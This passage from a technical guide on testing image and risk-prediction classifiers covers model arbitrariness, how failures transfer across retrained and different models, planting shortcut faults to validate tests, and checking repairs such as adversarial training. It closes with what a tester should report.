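When a classifier makes decisions about people, it matters whether a retrained copy would have decided differently, even if nobody knows the right answer. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure this with self-consistency, the chance that two models from the same training process give a person the same answer. If there are two possible answers and p(x) is the failure probability, self-consistency is

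p(x)² + (1 − p(x))².

It is 1 if the models always agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. Measuring it requires no labels, because it depends only on whether the models agree.

Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on random resamplings of COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether people will commit another crime. About half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning at least about 18% of the models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, it was about 0.5, so the prediction was little better than a coin toss. If the source model gets one of these people wrong, about half of the retrained models will too. The tester can then conclude that the decision was arbitrary, but can't infer much about the cause. Cooper and colleagues propose combining many models and giving no answer when they disagree too much. For medicine, Miller and Blume propose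 a decision flip rate, which measures how often a patient's recommended treatment changes when engineers retrain the model.

Arbitrariness isn't always this severe. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied data from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia use to assess the risk of reoffending. They built 78 models with similar accuracy but quite different weights for factors such as education. Two models chosen at random agreed on a person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed for nearly 70% of people. Most disagreements concerned people close to the cut-off between the two predictions. Agreement may have been high partly because the researchers required every model to follow the same common-sense rules, such as never raising someone's risk because of progress in rehabilitation.

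These models had high agreement but weren't accurate. The basic models the search started from were right about only 65% of people, and Singh and Castillo explain the agreement partly by the models making largely the same mistakes. For disputed cases, they suggest giving each person the lowest risk any model assigns. Compared with the basic models, this reduced the share of people wrongly predicted to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%.

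The effect on people also depends on how an organisation uses the predictions. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. The researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw, and a more favourable score made hardly any difference to an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also read essays and references, and the university had no automatic cut-off. If a system acted on the score alone, an applicant's result would depend on the arbitrary choice of model.

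*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) points out that a job seeker can usually apply to several employers, while a patient or a defendant often faces a single decision. A mistake that every employer's model makes is therefore much worse for the job seeker than a mistake that only one model makes, but the two can do equal harm to a patient.

### Comparison models that are too good

A transfer rate may be low simply because the comparison models are more capable and no longer have the weakness. D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. It classified 55.5% of the heavily pixelated images correctly, compared with 19.7% for the ResNet-50s.

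These two error rates limit the possible transfer rates. A ResNet-50 fails on 80.3% of the pixelated images and BiT on 44.5%, so BiT can share at most 55% of the ResNet-50's failures. A second ResNet-50 with the same error rate as the first must share at least 75%, because two sets that each cover 80.3% of the images have to overlap that much. A tester who used only BiT would therefore get a much lower transfer rate than one who used the second ResNet-50, even though both were checking the same failures.

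BiT's result may be a reason to switch models, but only comparison models of similar ability can show whether the failure is a quirk.

### What to investigate next

The table applies when the retrained copies use the source model's data and code, and the models with other architectures come from outside and use neither. "Yes" means that the models' error rate on these inputs is well above their baseline.

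| Do retrained copies fail? | Do other architectures fail? | Likely explanations | What to investigate next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A weakness that many models share, or hard inputs | Change the data, pretraining and architecture one at a time, and show the inputs to people |
| Yes | No | Bad private data, a planted trigger, a preprocessing bug, a shortcut of one architecture, or comparison models that are too strong | Train another architecture on the source model's data, and run the source model with newly written preprocessing code |
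| No | No | A quirk, a problem in the deployed system, or an underspecified training process | Run the source model and its copies through the same code, and count each copy's failures under similar conditions |
| No | Yes | Chance, or comparison models that are weak on this kind of input | Train more copies, and measure the baseline again on closely matched inputs |

When only the retrained copies fail, training another architecture on the same data helps separate the effect of the data from the effect of the architecture, as in the husky example. The tester should keep the preprocessing code the same in this comparison and change it in a separate test, because a bug in the shared code could look like a fault in the data.

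When neither group fails, the tester should first check that the copies went through the same code as the deployed model. Engineers often test copies in a clean development system, where a bug in the deployed code can't affect them. If the failure is a quirk, the company can replace the model with a retrained copy that gets the input right. It should run the full set of tests on the copy first, because the copy will have quirks of its own.

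## Confirming the verdict with planted faults and repaired models

A high transfer rate shows that models share a failure, but not why. To find the cause, the tester has to change something and see whether the failures change with it. The tester can do this in three ways, in rough order of effort: plant a known fault in a model and see whether the check finds it, run the failing inputs on a model that someone has already repaired, or repair the source model and test it again.

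### Planting a fault

Nobody knows all the true causes of a real classifier's failures, so it is impossible to measure how many of them a testing method finds. Dunn and colleagues therefore planted eight faults of their own. For each fault, they collected several hundred ImageNet photographs from two categories and arranged them, sometimes with deliberately wrong labels, so that an irrelevant detail predicted the label. In one set, every building under a clear sky was labelled "palace" and every building under a cloudy sky was labelled "castle". They trained a classifier on each set, then tested it on photographs that followed the rule and others that broke it, to confirm that it had learned the shortcut.

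They then made 200 tests for each classifier, half to change its answer from "palace" to "castle" and half to do the reverse. In a palace-to-castle test, an image generator called BigGAN drew a palace that the classifier recognised. A search program then adjusted the first six of the generator's 18 layers, which control broad features such as shape and setting, until the classifier confidently answered "castle". If the classifier relied on the sky, adding clouds was an easy way to change its answer. The researchers compared the pictures before and after, and counted the tests in which the planted detail had visibly changed in the expected direction.

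| Planted shortcut | Fault visible, starting from the first category | Fault visible, starting from the second |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow, husky on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace under clear sky, castle under cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Screen switched on, monitor switched off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver sloping down, ballpoint pen sloping up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug with handle on right, cup with handle on left | 15% | 16% |
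| Alp in strong colours, volcano in weak colours | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd with tongue in, golden retriever with tongue out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange with leaves, lemon without leaves | 69% | 11% |

Dunn and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low rates. The classifier may have learned some other detail that appeared alongside the intended one, or the generator may be bad at drawing the change. BigGAN rarely draws lemons among leaves, for instance, so the search could remove leaves from oranges much more easily than add them to lemons.

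The table lacks a column for unbiased classifiers, which would show how often the search makes the sky cloudier without a planted fault. If ImageNet's castles tend to have cloudier skies than its palaces, the search might add clouds to fool any classifier. The researchers did run the same pairs of categories on EfficientNet-B4, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers of the time, and produced at least 200 failing tests for each pair. They saw no similarly simple pattern in those failures, but didn't report how often the sky or the leaves changed. If the figure for an unbiased classifier were 10%, the 94% for colour would still be convincing, but the 9% for pens would not be evidence of a fault. The researchers also knew which fault they were looking for, so a stricter test would be to ask someone who didn't know to name the fault from the pictures.

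A tester can also use planted faults to check a transfer analysis. The tester trains six models on the biased photographs and five on the same photographs with correct labels and no bias, each with its own seed. The tester then collects inputs that one of the biased models gets wrong. If the analysis works, these failures will recur in the other five biased models far more often than in the unbiased ones. The trial should also include known quirks, such as images that only one of 50 retrained models gets wrong, because an analysis that classified every failure as a fault would find all the planted ones. Suppose the analysis reports a fault for seven of eight planted faults, but also for two of eight sets of quirks. If a quarter of the failures in real use come from faults, only about 54% of the failures it attributes to faults will actually come from them.

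Real faults are usually harder to recognise than planted ones. EfficientNet-B4's failures seemed to depend on patterns that people have no words for, so a method that finds all the planted faults may still miss many real ones.

### Running the tests on a repaired model

Dunn and colleagues also tested whether their generator exposed the same faults in ordinary classifiers as pixel-change attacks do. They treated failures as one fault if the same fix would solve them, so they tried a fix for pixel changes on both kinds of test. They called this a transferability analysis.

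The fix was adversarial training. For each training image x with label y, an attack looks for the change δ, within a set limit, that raises the loss L the most. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the changed image, so the whole process aims for

min over θ of Σ max over δ of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ).

Training a model to resist attacks used to be slow, because each training step needed a multi-step attack. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that a one-step attack from a random starting point works about as well, and trained an ImageNet model in 12 hours. Dunn and colleagues took a ResNet-50 from that work and another ResNet-50 hardened against a different kind of pixel change, and ran both on tests that had fooled an ordinary network.

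| Network that the tests had fooled | Repaired model | Pixel-change tests it got right | Generator-made tests it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | Other hardened ResNet-50 | 56% | 27% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Wong and colleagues' ResNet-50 | 53% | 24% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Other hardened ResNet-50 | 36% | 25% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Wong and colleagues' ResNet-50 | 32% | 22% |

Dunn and colleagues concluded that the generator finds different faults, since the fix for pixel changes helped much less on the generator's tests. The gap is 29 points for both repaired models when EfficientNet-B4 is the source, but only 10 or 11 points when ResNet-50 is. Several things besides a difference in cause could explain the smaller gap.

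The generator probably changed the true label of some test pictures. In an earlier experiment, people judged that about 80% of the altered pictures still showed the original category. If we assume the repaired model was wrong on all the rest, its score rises from 27% of all tests to 34% of the valid ones, still far below 56%. But for the tests from ResNet-50, the same adjustment raises its score from 25% to 31%, only five points below 36%.

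The unaltered pictures may also have been a problem. In that earlier experiment, *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020), five judges rejected about 53 of every 192 pictures before any alteration, although the classifier had given all of them the intended label. If both problems affected the later tests at these rates, only about 58% of the later tests were valid. The corrected scores would then be 47% against 56% for EfficientNet-B4's tests and 43% against 36% for ResNet-50's, which reverses the second comparison. This is close to a worst case. The pixel-change tests would need the same correction if they also started from generated pictures. To settle this, people would have to label every test, as they would for any generated input, and the tester would score only the valid ones.

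The repaired models' missing baseline error matters too, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Wong and colleagues' best model for CIFAR-10, for example, got 83.81% of ordinary images right. The usual baseline for altered images applies here, with the random changes made to the same generator layers. The size of these random changes matters because all 1,000 generated pictures that Dunn and colleagues measured differed from their starting pictures by more than the usual limit for pixel changes. Some may therefore have fooled the repaired models only because the changes were so large.

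EfficientNet-B4 and the repaired models have different architectures, so part of the 56% on the pixel-change tests may come from the architecture rather than the repair. The control is a ResNet-50 trained on the same data with a new seed and no adversarial training. If it passed 30% of the pixel-change tests and 20% of the generator's tests, the repair would have added 26 points to the first and 7 to the second, as Dunn and colleagues' explanation predicts. If it passed 50% and 20%, the repair would have added 6 and 7 points, and the whole gap between the two kinds of test would come from the change of architecture.

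The same control would show whether the repair introduced a weakness of its own. In the 2020 experiment, the researchers attacked each model from scratch and measured how much they had to change the generator's first six layers to fool that model. The average was 89 for an ordinary ResNet-50, but only 33 and 29 for the two hardened ones. This supports, without relying on transfer, the claim that a fix for pixel changes doesn't cure failures on the generator's tests. It also means that the hardening itself may cause the hardened models' failures on those tests, so the failures are poor evidence that a fault in the original model survived the repair.

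Before relying on a repaired model, the tester should check that the repair worked. Wong and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 model with a one-step attack that always started from the unaltered image. The model got 85.18% of ordinary images right, but 0% under a stronger attack. A tester using that model would see the failures persist and wrongly conclude that they had a different cause. Dunn and colleagues' two repaired models resisted only 31% and 35% of new pixel attacks at the strengths the researchers cite, so even the intended repair was partial.

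### Repairing the source model and testing it again

When no repaired model exists, the tester can make one by grouping failures that seem to have the same cause, adding part of one group to the training data, and retraining. If the guess about the cause is right, the model should improve on the rest of that group, improve much less on other groups, and keep its ordinary accuracy.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) describes an automatic way to form the groups. *CAFD* (2026) also uses this method to estimate the number of faults. A pretrained network converts each failing image into a list of numbers, and a clustering program groups images with similar numbers, correct labels and wrong answers. One CIFAR-10 network's 2,880 failures fell into 187 groups, apart from a few outliers. To check that each group had its own cause, the researchers retrained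 the network on the original data plus 85% of a group, then tested it on the other 15% and on all other groups. They did this five times for each of the ten largest groups in each of two networks, for a total of 100 retraining runs.

Tambon and colleagues repeated the experiment on generated tests, some made with Dunn and colleagues' generator method. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives and Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to steering a car and detecting malicious Android apps. The original model scored zero on every group because the groups contain only its failures.

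| Experiment | Held-out part of the same group | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 study, two CIFAR-10 networks | 67% and 69% | 28% and 30% |
| Tambon and colleagues, generator-made images, two networks | 51% and 57% | 7% and 9% |
| Tambon and colleagues, altered film reviews, two networks | 95% and 91% | 33% and 40% |
| Zhang and colleagues, handwritten digits | 67% | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues, steering angles | 87% | 19% |
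| Zhang and colleagues, Android apps | 81% | 32% |
| Zhang and colleagues, film reviews | 79% | 16% |

The difference between the columns is large everywhere, so the groups do seem to reflect different causes. It is less clear how much of each score comes from the repair. Some of the failures are quirks, so a copy retrained on the original data alone would also get some of these inputs right. That copy's score would be the proper baseline for both columns, but none of the three experiments included one. Tambon and colleagues made most of their failing inputs to fool other kinds of model, so these had already transferred to the model they were testing. Few of them are likely to be quirks, which may be why retraining fixed so little outside the chosen group. The film reviews have only two labels, so any change of answer turns a failure into a success.

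Another possible flaw in the 2021 study is that the model trained on some of the held-out images. The study's groups mix failures from the training and test sets, and the researchers included the whole original training set when they retrained.

A repair can also fix one mistake by causing the opposite one. A group might consist entirely of photographs of cats that the model called "dog". After training on many more such photographs, the model may answer "cat" more often, which corrects its answers on the held-out cats but makes it mislabel some dogs. The tester therefore also needs to test similar photographs of dogs.

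*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) included this control. With its system, AdaVision, a person describes a kind of picture, such as "lemon tea with lemon", and marks which of the matching web images a classifier gets wrong. The system then looks for more images like the failures. The researchers fine-tuned a large vision transformer on 600 images, 20 from each of 30 such topics in six categories. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 600 ordinary web images of the same categories. The original model tended to mistake a lemon beside tea for consommé, so they checked that the repaired model still recognised consommé. They tested 18 other lookalikes in the same way.

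| Images tested | Accuracy before | After training on ordinary images | After training on the 30 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images of the 30 topics | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| The same topics, from Google Images | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Lookalikes from other categories | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| Other difficult topics in the same six categories | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| All of ImageNet | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

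The repair worked and did no visible damage elsewhere. The model also improved on Google's images, which shows that it hadn't just adapted to one collection of pictures, a possibility that Wiles and colleagues' repair left open. But training on ordinary images also produced more than half of the gain on the 30 topics (9.9 of 18.6 points).

The fourth row makes the cause less clear. Training on the 30 topics instead of ordinary images added 8.7 points on those topics and 9.1 points on topics it hadn't targeted. The effect was still somewhat specific, because the training removed half of the remaining errors on the targeted topics and only about a quarter on the others. The 30 topics probably aren't 30 separate faults. Many may come from a general difficulty with unusual pictures of these six categories.

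AdaVision's topics also allow a cleaner transfer test, using newly collected images from the topics. The researchers didn't select these images for fooling either model, so the results avoid the selection problem that comes with reusing the original failures. The transformer failed on 28% of the new images, compared with 1% of plain photographs of the same categories. A ResNet-50, which wasn't used to choose the topics, failed on 57% of the new images and 16% of the plain photographs.

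More recent repairs aim at narrower causes. In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for traits that were rare in the data and that a classifier handled badly, then edited training photographs to add them. For a classifier of ten kinds of household object, they added 100 edited images to 10,400 originals. Accuracy rose from 69.90% to 74.76% on pink objects and from 65.85% to 75.61% on fabric ones, while accuracy on objects in front of rocks, which they hadn't targeted, stayed the same. These percentages would fit groups of 103 pink objects and 41 fabric ones. If so, the repair fixed a net five photographs in the first group and four in the second, and retraining with a new random seed alone might produce gains as large. Training several copies with the repair and several without it would show whether it does.

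Xu and colleagues also tried a repair that should not have worked, on a classifier that judged whether a person was wearing lipstick. The classifier did badly on people with yellow hair but not on people with red hair, although both were rare in the data. Adding edited faces with yellow hair raised its accuracy on such faces by 5.14 points, whereas adding faces with red hair lowered its accuracy on red-haired people by 0.81 points. Adding examples of a rare trait evidently doesn't help by itself, which makes the yellow-hair diagnosis more believable.

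*GH-ESD* (2025) used a different control for a program that finds bicycles in photographs. The program often missed bicycles partly hidden by a person, so the researchers gave such photographs more weight in training. This improved its results on bicycles more than ordinary training on every bicycle photograph did. Ordinary extra training is the minimum comparison, since almost any additional training on the right category may help.

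### What to report

Someone else should be able to repeat the check and reach a different verdict if the evidence supports one. The table lists what the tester should state, with invented entries that continue the example of 5,000 photographs.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The source model and how engineers trained it | ResNet-50, trained from scratch on the company's own photographs, seed 1 |
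| Where the failing inputs came from and how the tester chose them | All 400 mistakes on 5,000 photographs; no confidence threshold |
| Who checked the inputs, and what they changed | Five annotators per photograph, before any comparison; 31 labels corrected, 12 photographs removed |
| Any attack or generator, with its settings | None |
| The comparison models, what they share with the source, and whether the search used them | A copy with a new seed; a transformer trained on other photographs; neither used in the search |
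| Transfer rates, as counts | Copy 240 of 400; transformer 120 of 400 |
| Baseline error on similar inputs | 8% for both models |
| The excess and its uncertainty | Transformer 22 points, with a 95% interval of 18 to 26 |
| Same-error transfer | 84 of the transformer's 120 shared failures |
| Evidence about the cause | Training on half of the night-time failures fixed 70% of the other half; retraining without them fixed 40%; daytime accuracy unchanged |
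| The verdict, the pool of models it covers and the date | Night-time failures: a fault of models trained on these photographs, December 2026; cause of the other failures unknown |

The tester should also publish every model's answer to every photograph, including those the source model got right. Readers could then recalculate the baseline for animals alone, drop a photograph whose label looks wrong, or add a new comparison model later. The tester should report failed repairs too. If adding night-time photographs had fixed no more failures than plain retraining, the next investigator would know to look for a different cause.
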